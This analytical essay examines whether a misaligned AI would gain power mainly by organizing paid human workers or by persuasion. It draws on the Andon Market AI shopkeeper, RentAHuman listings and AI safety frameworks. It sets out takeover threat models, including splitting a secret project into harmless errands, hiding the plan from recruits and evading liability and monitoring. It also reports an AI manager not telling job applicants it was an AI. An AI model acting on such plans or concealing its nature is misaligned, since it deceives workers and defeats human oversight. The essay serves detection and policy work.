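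It is hard to tell how much of this Luna does alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood or changing the staff schedule. It says Luna makes most of them without human input and asks "the Board" for help when tools break or strategy is uncertain. The Next Web judges that every important decision has followed a human prompt. Both accounts may be roughly right. One instruction to open a shop led to hundreds of choices that nobody at Andon Labs had to make, but the most serious decision about an employee came only after people intervened.

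Earlier trials went worse. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged the company's agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and none made a meaningful profit despite regular help. Anthropic had similar trouble with a shop in its lunchroom, where employees talked an AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared after the company gave the shopkeeper a better model and better tools, so any verdict on Luna could also go out of date quickly.

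### Hiring

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. When the Stockholm café's AI needed a barista, it posted the job, read the résumés, held the interviews and made the offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026).

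Luna sometimes did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. Luna had no secret plan to protect, but an ordinary business reason was enough for it to leave people unaware of who they would be working for. The technician who connects a rack for what looks like a hosting company is in the same position.

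The quality of the hiring is less impressive. SUCCESS (2026) reports that Luna set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. One of the first three employees was late for most shifts. Three employees are too few to judge a recruiter by, and human managers also hire people who are often late, but a ten-minute call gives an interviewer little information about a candidate. When Luna searched for contractors, it picked a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront, apparently because it never got past the locations starting with A in a menu.

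The applicants also didn't have to rely on Luna's word alone, because Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. An AI acting against its developers' wishes would need its own company, or a person willing to sign for one, before it could offer the same terms.

### Half a million profiles

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search a list of workers, post paid tasks and book people directly through software. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, but it had far less visible work to offer them. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the visible listings on February 20 and found only 303. Some had room for hundreds of people, so the listings offered 12,049 places in total.

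A profile shows only that somebody filled in a form. For AI-directed work to happen, an AI has to decide on a task, post it, choose a worker and get a result. The numbers fall at each step. In February, 39 of the 303 listings had a worker assigned, 9 were partly full and 37 counted as completed, but 35 of those 37 showed no worker. That leaves about 50 listings with a recorded hire. About a third of all listings came through the site's software channels instead of its web pages. If the same was true of the 50, software posted about 16 of them, and people may have written many of those and used a program to send them.

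The site's labels don't show who was behind a task either. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected a larger set of listings on May 31, nearly all from RentAHuman, and removed advertisements and other entries that offered no task.

| | February 20 | May 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Label: human | 300 | 676 |
| Label: agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
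| Some other label | 3 | 31 |
| Already cancelled | 50 | 404 |

In May, 87% of the listings carried a human label and 9% an agent or bot label, but these labels come from users or the site, and nobody has verified them. In February, all 99 listings that had come through the software channels carried a human label, so an AI's tasks could easily have been among them. An agent label can also be wrong, because someone can call an account a bot and write every task by hand. The 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names. One name accounts for half of them and also appears on 13 listings with a human label.

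Of the listings with an agent label, 75% were for something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. One would expect this difference if AI agents were hiring people for jobs they could not do themselves. YeckehZaare treats this explanation only as a hypothesis, because so few names are involved and 30 of the 72 listings were for research fieldwork. The study covers what was requested and does not show whether anyone did the work.

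RentAHuman provides some evidence about willingness. The 303 February listings had drawn 50,953 applications, more than four for every place, even though the median price was only $25 per worker. Supporters of the organization view would expect this surplus of applicants, but it could also be because very few AI agents in February had both money and permission to spend it.

### Assigning the work

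Someone who has agreed to work still needs sensible instructions, and both Andon shops have had trouble with these. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the café's manager, an AI called Mona. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were going bad too quickly. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see the strangest orders.

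Luna's mistakes were similar. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if anyone could come in.

A worse failure happened while Luna was offline. Two members of a hospital's digital psychiatry division visited in June and tried to buy mugs, but nobody had authorized the employee on duty to take payment in any form. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other. The mugs arrived broken. Human managers usually leave someone in charge of sales when they are away, but Luna had kept nearly all the authority for itself.

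In Stockholm, the staff caught mistakes such as an order of eggs for a kitchen without a stove because they knew what a café is for. A misaligned AI would often have to do without this help, because keeping its plan secret would mean hiding it from the people it recruits. A technician who believes she works for a hosting company can report a cable that doesn't fit, but she can't warn that the whole plan is foolish.

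### Watching the workers

Employers already use software to monitor staff on a large scale. Jason Thatcher, an information systems professor, says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) that AI systems increasingly provide oversight and quality control, though people usually think of AI as a tool. Luna also monitored staff in the shop's early weeks. It reviewed camera footage, saw an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour and updated the employee handbook.

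Where there are no cameras, the worker can supply the evidence. In the May listings from RentAHuman, 37% asked for a photograph as proof of the work, 27% for a video and 31% for something that identified the worker. Some listings asked for more than one of these. An AI could check thousands of such photographs far faster than a human supervisor could. But a photograph of a cable plugged into a socket doesn't show whether the other end is connected. Workers can also use AI tools to make a convincing picture of a job that nobody did.

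AI already seems good at collecting evidence but less good at using it. Luna could see from the cameras when the shop was closed in the middle of a shift, but for months this led only to warnings.

### Seventeen late arrivals

One employee at Andon Market was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop sometimes stayed shut for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, in the same handbook it had updated after seeing the phone. The handbook then disappeared from Luna's memory, for reasons Andon Labs could not fully explain.

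The employee seems to have noticed how little Luna could enforce. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports, from Andon Labs' own account, that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store when nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna replied "STOP" but could not intervene in person, as a human manager might have.

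In August, someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and moved to dismissal only after more prompting, in which a staff member told it the employee had already received warnings. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says Luna had been giving the employee escalating warnings and extra training for months. If both reports are right, Luna had lost track of its own warnings as well as its rules.

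People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it. Luna then quickly looked for a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

Andon Labs said this was, as far as it knew, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, though it added that Luna "needed a nudge from us". The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. A part-time colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that he agreed the employee had been unreliable. He called the job the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about whether the shop would ever make money.

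In the case for organization, an AI had three advantages over a human boss: plenty of attention, complete records and consistency. Luna fell short on all three with a staff of about three people. The records existed, but Luna did not look at them until someone told it to. So before one copy of an AI can pick up exactly where another left off by reading its files, the new copy has to know that the files are there and that they matter today.

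Unlike a misaligned AI, Luna had a company behind it that could end the employment. An AI that runs a secret project can stop paying a recruit, but the recruit then has a grievance, free time and the AI's messages on their phone. It might be safer to keep paying a recruit who does nothing, and recruits who realized this could take advantage of it.

### Effort under an AI evaluator

Laboratory experiments can show how people respond to an AI boss. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong et al., 2025), 382 people did production tasks in Minecraft, and their pay depended on ratings from human managers, an AI or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings, which cut wages by 40%, yet its workers were no less motivated and did not find the treatment less fair. They reacted less emotionally to a poor rating from an AI than to one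 from a person.

Cheap labor would help an AI a lot if it had to earn its own money. In the earlier example with 1,296 workers under direct supervision, each worker cost 50 a day and produced 80. Cutting pay by 40% would raise the daily surplus per worker from 30 to 50. But those participants were playing a short game with no unions, rent or better job offers. The emotional calm may also be a disadvantage, because people who don't much mind what an AI thinks of their work may not mind disappointing it.

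Almog and colleagues (2026) found that people produced more under AI evaluation, but that the work was worse. A likely reason is that people work toward whatever they think the evaluator counts. Human bosses have this problem too, especially those who pay by the piece.

Whether the trade is good depends on the work. If the job is putting up posters, 120 with 10 crooked are better than 100 straight ones. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and workers get each step right 95% of the time, the plan works about 36% of the time. If hurrying lowers their reliability to 90%, it works only about 12% of the time. These numbers are invented, and an AI could avoid much of the loss by checking each step before starting the next. Connecting a secret data center is more like the 20-step plan than like putting up posters, so the lower quality counts against the organization view more than the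 higher output supports it.

### Fitting the pieces together

Coordination is the part of organization with the least evidence from real workers. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (October 2025), Masters and colleagues set out a research agenda for it. They want an AI "manager agent" that can break a large goal into tasks, work out how they depend on each other, assign them to people and AI workers, follow progress and change the plan when something goes wrong. They also built a simulator and used it to test GPT-5-based managers on 20 projects. The managers had difficulty finishing the work quickly while respecting the constraints.

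The workers in those tests were simulated, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Newer systems have coordinated much larger groups, including the 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident, but those were groups of AI agents. AI agents answer within seconds, read everything they receive and have no obligations outside work, so a system that can direct a thousand of them might still fail to direct a dozen people.

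Much simpler software has directed people for years, on a larger scale than anything Andon Labs has done. Ride-hailing apps tell millions of drivers where to go next, track them by phone and drop those with bad ratings. These apps show that people will take orders from a program every day if they are paid.

But the trips hardly depend on one another. If one driver gets lost, only that driver's passenger is late. People at the company also worked out in advance what the job is, what can go wrong and what counts as doing it well. A takeover plan would consist largely of jobs that nobody had organized before, and many of them could not start until others had finished. The electrician can't begin before the lease is signed, and if the chips are late, someone has to decide whether to pay him to wait. An AI could use existing delivery and ride-hailing services for the routine jobs, but it would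 have to plan the rest itself, and Mona's trouble with the tomatoes suggests it might do that badly.

### Who is responsible?

If Luna had recommended firing someone for an illegal reason, the employee could have sued Andon Labs. The company chose the AI, employed the staff and carried out the dismissal, so it could hardly have blamed Luna. Petersson has said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. People who stand to lose from Luna's bad decisions therefore have a reason to read what it writes.

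*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (April 2026) considers who is responsible when an AI hires people without a human directing it to. If a man tricks a courier into collecting servers that belong to someone else, the law in many countries treats the man as the thief and the courier as his innocent instrument. If an AI tricks the courier, the courier is still innocent, but no court can try the AI. The AI's developer and user did not intend a theft and may not have known about it, so there might be nobody who could go to prison for it.

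A courier who guessed the truth and took the servers anyway could still be guilty, and the servers' owner might sue whoever gave the AI a bank card and then failed to supervise the AI. Proving negligence would be difficult if the AI had split the job into harmless errands for five people from a site like RentAHuman, and if the AI's user had never heard of any of them. In February, RentAHuman's workers could not tell from the site's labels whether they were dealing with a person.

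The lack of a defendant would help the AI mainly by weakening oversight by the people around it. A company that has to pay for whatever its agent does will look for strange invoices, but it has less reason to look if it expects no consequences. Such invoices are among the best chances of catching a secret project early. The direct protection is small, since the AI's developer can switch it off without convicting anyone.

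### Better than a human manager?

No published trial shows an AI coordinating many people better than human managers do. Even the small trials have no fair comparison, because nobody has given a human manager the same lease, $100,000 and street in Cow Hollow. Andon Market has not made a profit, and The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the café struggles too. But many new shops with human owners lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. Dong and colleagues did compare human and AI managers, but only at rating individual work and setting pay.

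The organization view could still be right about scale, since 432 copies of a more competent Luna, with three employees each, could supervise the 1,296 workers in the earlier example.

Copying Luna would also copy its faults. Among 432 human managers, some would be lazy and some strict, and the strict ones would notice that the others' shops were closed. Copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes, such as losing the handbook or excusing an employee. An organization that depends on them could have the same weakness everywhere, which a human company of the same size usually avoids without trying.

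Some of these faults look fairly easy to fix, however. An attendance system from the 1990s could have counted the late arrivals, and somebody could connect one to Luna in an afternoon. Stronger models may also need less of this kind of help. Petersson expects future models to pursue their goals more ruthlessly, and worries that people won't want to live with bosses like that. It is harder to fix an AI's judgment of what a particular group of people can do with what they have, which can depend on details such as whether they own a stove. In Stockholm the baristas supplied that judgment, because they wanted the café to work and could tell Mona when it was wrong.

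## What signs would tell the explanations apart?

Andon Labs openly put an AI in charge of its shop, and anyone in San Francisco could walk in and talk to it. A misaligned AI would not announce its role, so banks, police forces, journalists and AI companies might each have a few odd facts and would have to work out from them what the AI was doing and what kind of help it depended on.

### What each position predicts

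If the organization view is right, most recruits do ordinary work for ordinary pay. An AI therefore has to pay many people from accounts it controls, and a growing number of people have to take instructions from software with no human manager in between. One shop with three employees would be weak evidence of this, but thirty companies with 1,200 employees in total, all taking orders from the same AI, would be much stronger evidence, especially if the companies had no other connection.

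The organization view also predicts that separate jobs will add up to a result that no participant chose. Much honest work looks like this to the people doing it. A machinist who makes hinges may not know which airplane they end up in. But someone at the aircraft company decided to build the airplane, and an investigator who follows the purchase orders will find that person. With the secret rack of servers, the investigator would get from the technician to a hosting company, and then to a lawyer who had dealt with the company only by email, but would never reach anyone who wanted the servers.

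The persuasion view predicts that people will make sacrifices for an AI without pay, and that their belief will last after contact ends. In the debating experiments, most of the effect of one conversation with an AI had faded within ten months, so a conviction that lasted a year without contact would be unusual.

If an AI is gaining power through persuasion, we would also expect officials to change their decisions after talking with it privately. A single reversal is weak evidence, because the advice may have been good. Suppose a ministry randomly divides 200 officials into two equal groups, and gives one group an AI adviser in January and the other in July. By the end of June, 20 officials in the January group and 5 in the July group have reversed a recorded decision. The AI probably accounts for about 15 of the January group's reversals. The adviser may simply be useful if that group's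 reversals concern unrelated matters such as fishing quotas, school meals and a bridge. But if 13 of them gave AI systems more access to government computers, the ministry should check the conversations for manipulation.

On the third view, AI's influence grows while fewer people are involved. A rough measure is the number of decisions per person who could refuse to carry one out. A benefits office where 400 clerks approve 800,000 payments a year has 2,000 payments per clerk. If an AI does the approving and 20 people remain, there are 40,000 payments per person. Budgets and staff lists would show the change clearly, but the same change would appear in every office that automates to save money.

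The balance between recruits and jobs is a more direct sign of which ability is the main constraint. An AI that lacks organizational ability will have more willing recruits than it can direct, while one that lacks persuasive ability will have jobs it can't fill. RentAHuman's surplus of applicants was weak evidence that organization is what AIs lack.

| Sign | Position that predicts it | Innocent explanation | Who could observe it |
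|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts an AI controls pay many people | Organization | A business has automated its payments | Banks, payment companies, tax offices |
| More people work without a human manager | Organization | Delivery and ride-hailing apps are growing | Labor inspectors, job platforms, unions |
| Separate jobs produce a result no participant chose | Organization | A client chose it and kept it confidential | Investigators with records from several firms |
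| Willing people wait for tasks | Organization | Work is scarce | Job platforms, the recruits themselves |
| Tasks wait for willing people | Persuasion | The pay is too low | Job platforms |
| People take unpaid, costly action for an AI | Persuasion | They are fond of a chatbot, or already held the cause | Families, forum moderators, journalists |
| Belief lasts after contact ends | Persuasion | Friends who share the belief keep it alive | Researchers who interview the same people again |
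| Officials change decisions after private talks with an AI | Persuasion | The advice was good | Colleagues, auditors, the AI's developer |
| AI influence grows while fewer people are involved | People matter little | Automation saves money | Auditors, regulators, shareholders |

Hardly anyone in the last column could see more than one or two of these signs. A bank sees the payments but not what the recipients believe. The developer can read the conversations but doesn't know what people did afterward, and it can't read any conversations if the AI is running on computers the developer doesn't know about.

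### Stopping the money, the contact or the coordinator

Investigators can learn which methods an AI uses by observing it, but they could learn which ones it needs only by interrupting a method and seeing whether the activity continued.

Investigators could stop the payments and change nothing else. People who work for an AI because it pays them will leave, though some may stay for a few weeks in the hope of getting their wages, as employees of a failing company often do. If 180 of 200 recruits have left after the second missed payday, most of them were working for the money. If 150 are still working, they have another reason. It might be belief, but victims of blackmail would also keep working without pay, so investigators should ask about threats before concluding that the AI persuaded them.

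They could instead end the contact while the wages keep arriving for the time being. An employee would finish the current job and wait for the next one, while a believer would think of something to do. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was an accidental test of this kind. Its users began a campaign within hours, but it was to get the contact back, and they had lost it for only a few days.

Removing only the coordinator is harder. People would keep their pay and conversations, but each copy of the AI would lose access to the shared plan and the other copies. On the organization view, everyone would stay about as busy as before, but their work would stop fitting together. For example, the chips might arrive before the lease begins, or two electricians might turn up at the same building. On the persuasion view, less should change, because a general who believes in the AI already has a staff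 to coordinate the army.

| Interruption | If organization matters most | If persuasion matters most | If people matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the payments | Most work stops after a missed payday or two | Most work continues | Little changes |
| End the contact | People finish their current job and wait | People carry on by themselves | Little changes |
| Remove the coordinator | People stay busy, but the results no longer fit together | Existing organizations carry on | AI agents may lose their way |

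The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why the coordinator has to be removed while the other agents keep running. The attack's central coordinators and many ordinary agents stopped at about the same time, so losing either group could explain the later drop in activity.

Ideally, investigators would interrupt only part of an operation. If they had found 400 recruits in 40 towns, they could stop the payments in ten towns, end the contact in ten, remove the coordinator in ten and leave ten alone. They should randomly assign whole towns rather than individual people, because recruits in the same town rely on each other's work and would soon tell each other what had changed.

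The police would probably stop everything at once, which is safer but wouldn't show what held the operation together. They do sometimes keep a criminal business running to learn from it. In 2017, the Dutch police secretly ran Hansa, an online drug market, for about a month before closing it. But a government seems very unlikely to take that risk with a suspected takeover, since the AI might notice, warn its recruits and move its money. Clean tests are more likely in trials with people who have agreed to take part. Researchers can't withhold wages they owe, but they can offer a bonus in some weeks and not in others.

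### Mixed cases

Suppose an AI convinces a retired software executive that it deserves to survive, and she pays 500 people to build it a data center. If the police freeze her accounts, the builders go home, which looks like evidence for organization. But they also go home if her family takes away her phone and she stops believing the AI, because she no longer pays them, and that looks like evidence for persuasion. Neither result shows which explanation is right, because the plan needed both her conviction and the builders' wages.

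An observer learns more by slightly weakening the AI's persuasion or organization than by removing either one. Suppose an AI has 100 willing recruits but can plan and check the work of only 40. If it lost a quarter of its recruits, 75 would remain and 40 could still work, but if it lost a quarter of its planning capacity, only 30 could. This AI would gain from better organization but not from more recruits. If it had 40 recruits and enough capacity for 100, the result would be reversed, and it would need to persuade more people.

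This is fairly close to the definition of the main lever, but it describes only one moment. Once the AI with 100 recruits can supervise all of them, more planning capacity doesn't help until it finds more people. The main lever could therefore change several times during one takeover, and two observers who looked in different months could name different levers and both be right.

People's motives also change. Someone may take a job for the money and believe in the project six months later, or start as a volunteer and later join the payroll, as many party workers have done. Interviewing people when they join would help, as would recording when they were first paid and when they first expressed support for the project. Investigators should also ask what an official received. A minister who reverses a decision after an AI offers to help with his reelection campaign has made a trade, and he may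 not have been persuaded that the decision was wrong.

A fall in the number of people an AI uses can also be misleading. An AI might use recruits for two years and then replace them with robots. Someone who had only the last year's figures would find that they fit the third view very well and conclude that people had never mattered.

A scenario labeled with one method can involve several. TakeoverBench, a public tracker of dangerous capabilities, has a page titled *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, but the AI it imagines also relies on long-term planning. Measuring only how convincing the AI's messages were would miss part of what made it dangerous.

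### How much weight to give a sign

The usual way to weigh such evidence is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a sign if one view is right divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is right. Suppose an observer sets the third view aside, thinks organization and persuasion equally likely to be an AI's main method, and then learns that accounts under an AI's control are paying hundreds of people. To use invented numbers, the chance of seeing this is 30% under the organization view and 10% under the persuasion view. The sign is three times as likely under the organization view, so the odds favoring that view rise from even to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. A second independent sign with the same ratio raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

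Treating the payments and the people working without a human manager as independent signs would greatly exaggerate the evidence. An observer who has already seen the payments should expect to find such people, because somebody is presumably doing something for the money. If the chance of finding them is then 90% under organization and 75% under persuasion, the ratio is only 1.2, and the odds rise from 3:1 to 3.6:1.

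The absence of a sign is also evidence, though usually weaker evidence than its presence. The probability of seeing no large payments is 70% under organization and 90% under persuasion, so an observer who sees none should lower their confidence in organization from 50% to about 44%. This assumes that somebody looked for the payments. If no bank checks whether a person or a program controls an account, for example, a lack of reports about program-controlled accounts is very weak evidence.

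A more serious problem is that most strange payments have nothing to do with a takeover. Suppose the observer starts by giving a 98% chance to an ordinary business and 1% each to an AI gaining power mainly through organization or persuasion. Suppose also that large payments have a 10% chance of appearing both in an ordinary business and under the persuasion view. A chain of orders with no person at the top is much rarer in an ordinary business, at 0.1%, but has a 20% chance under organization and a 2% chance under persuasion.

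| Explanation | At the start | After the payments | After a second, equally common sign | With only the chain of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 98% | 96% | 91% | 31% |
| Takeover through organization | 1% | 3% | 8% | 63% |
| Takeover through persuasion | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |

After seeing two common signs, an observer should consider organization nine times as likely as persuasion, but still be fairly sure that nothing is wrong. One distinctive sign is stronger evidence than both common signs together, but investigators would need much longer to find it because they would have to trace every order to its source. The 0.1% figure is also a guess about something nobody has counted.

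### What companies and governments measure now

AI companies measure persuasion much more than the ability to direct people. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025, and Google kept it in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of its conversations, it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a good deal.

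Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. So when a model reaches the misuse threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards are good enough before releasing it to outside users, but not before using it inside the company. Google's own staff are the people a misaligned model would meet first, and one version of the persuasion view begins with an AI that wins over the head of the company that built it. A separate threshold covers risky internal use, but it is defined by whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight, and does not include persuasiveness.

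The measurements behind the manipulation threshold include the DeepMind experiments described earlier. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google measures both how often a model changes minds and how often it tries manipulative tactics. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, and the model was least successful on health. King cautions that behavior in a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. Google plans to study next how sound, video and tool use affect manipulation. Tool use matters to the dispute about organization because it could let an AI send money and book appointments as well as argue.

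OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The trial version listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided AI safety experts.

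OpenAI's list includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. An AI adviser that wins a minister's trust over three years does nothing instantaneous, and by the time anyone could show that the damage was beyond remedy, it would be too late to prepare. Limits on political campaigning deal mainly with people who use a model to persuade others. The rules for model behavior would apply to an AI persuading someone for its own purposes, but a misaligned AI might not follow them.

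The framework may change soon. OpenAI promised to extend it after the attack on Hugging Face, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the work as a rewrite. But on September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its newest model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's new monitoring system may be more useful here than the list of risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These investigators review the model's reasoning and tool use, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat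 safeguards. Sending an email that offers an electrician $400 is also tool use, so a system like this could look for unauthorized hiring if OpenAI configured it to.

The EU has the broadest definition of harmful manipulation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission. That chapter (European Commission, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess for its most advanced models. The definition covers manipulating large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers", so it includes the captured leader that the persuasion view relies on. It also mentions people who cannot reasonably detect the influence.

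The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) objected that this wording is too abstract to act on, and asked for concrete threats such as fake messages that discourage people from voting. Concrete examples would probably make testing easier, but a list of only election threats would leave out the private adviser, who may matter more to a misaligned AI than any voter.

Two other efforts measure narrower things. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports on tests for manipulation. The research group FAR.AI checks whether models try to persuade people of harmful ideas when a user asks them to. In August 2025, the most cautious model it tested still tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. In the follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Google's newer model did worse than its older one.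 Refusals are reassuring about misuse, but they show less about an AI with its own reasons to persuade someone, because nobody would be asking it to.

### AI-directed work

Google's thresholds, OpenAI's tracked risks and the EU's four compulsory risks do not include the ability to hire and direct people. The EU code also lists 14 capabilities that could be a source of risk, including persuasion, long-term planning, tool use and control of physical systems, but not control of people. Planning and autonomy overlap with control of people a little. The list is open-ended, so a company could add control of people itself.

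The code's rules on reporting accidents and attacks have a similar gap. If a company learned that its model had copied itself to a server rack in a rented building, it would have to report this within five days. The deadline would be two days if the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if it had caused a death, and fifteen if it had seriously harmed health or property. But if the company learned only that the model had hired 1,000 people for harmless errands, it would have nothing to report until someone was hurt or lost property, unless the hiring had broken laws that protect fundamental rights.

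One public register does contain a case. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on Andon Market, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, appears under human resource management. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Entries have a field for business function, so a researcher could count those about managing staff and see whether they become more common. But the monitor finds cases through news reports, so it would probably miss an AI that hired people quietly and paid them on time.

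Labor law comes closer in some ways. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until December 2, 2026 to put into national law, requires companies such as ride-hailing firms to tell workers about the software that monitors them and to report how many people work through their platforms. A human must also decide whether to close a worker's account. But these duties apply to the platform, and an AI that posts jobs there is a customer. The platform's reports need not show how many workers the AI has hired.

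A direct test of organizing ability would not be very hard to design. Researchers could give an AI and an experienced human manager the same budget, similar groups of 30 paid volunteers and three weeks to open a small exhibition, a project in which many jobs can't start until others are finished. They would record how much got finished, how long people were idle and how often someone had to rescue the project. Repeating the test with 10 and 100 people would show whether the AI's advantage grows with numbers, as it should if the organization view is right. To test on a small scale which ability is the main lever, the researchers could also give some groups an AI with better planning tools and others one with more skill at winning people over, and compare the gains.

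Tests of persuasion instead need to run longer. An experiment that followed people for a year while they used the same AI adviser for real decisions would reveal more about trusted advisers than another ten thousand short conversations. But the volunteers would have to know that the adviser might sometimes try to mislead them, which would make them warier than the politician in the story.

A register of AI-directed work could be fairly simple. Any business in which one AI system instructs more than, say, 50 people without a human manager would report the number of people, the source of the money and the name of a legally responsible person. A misaligned AI would not register, but a bank or job platform could ask for the registration before handling payments to the fifty-first person, much as banks already ask companies to prove who owns them. The AI would then have to keep to 50 people, split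 its work among many accounts, or find a person willing to sign the registration.
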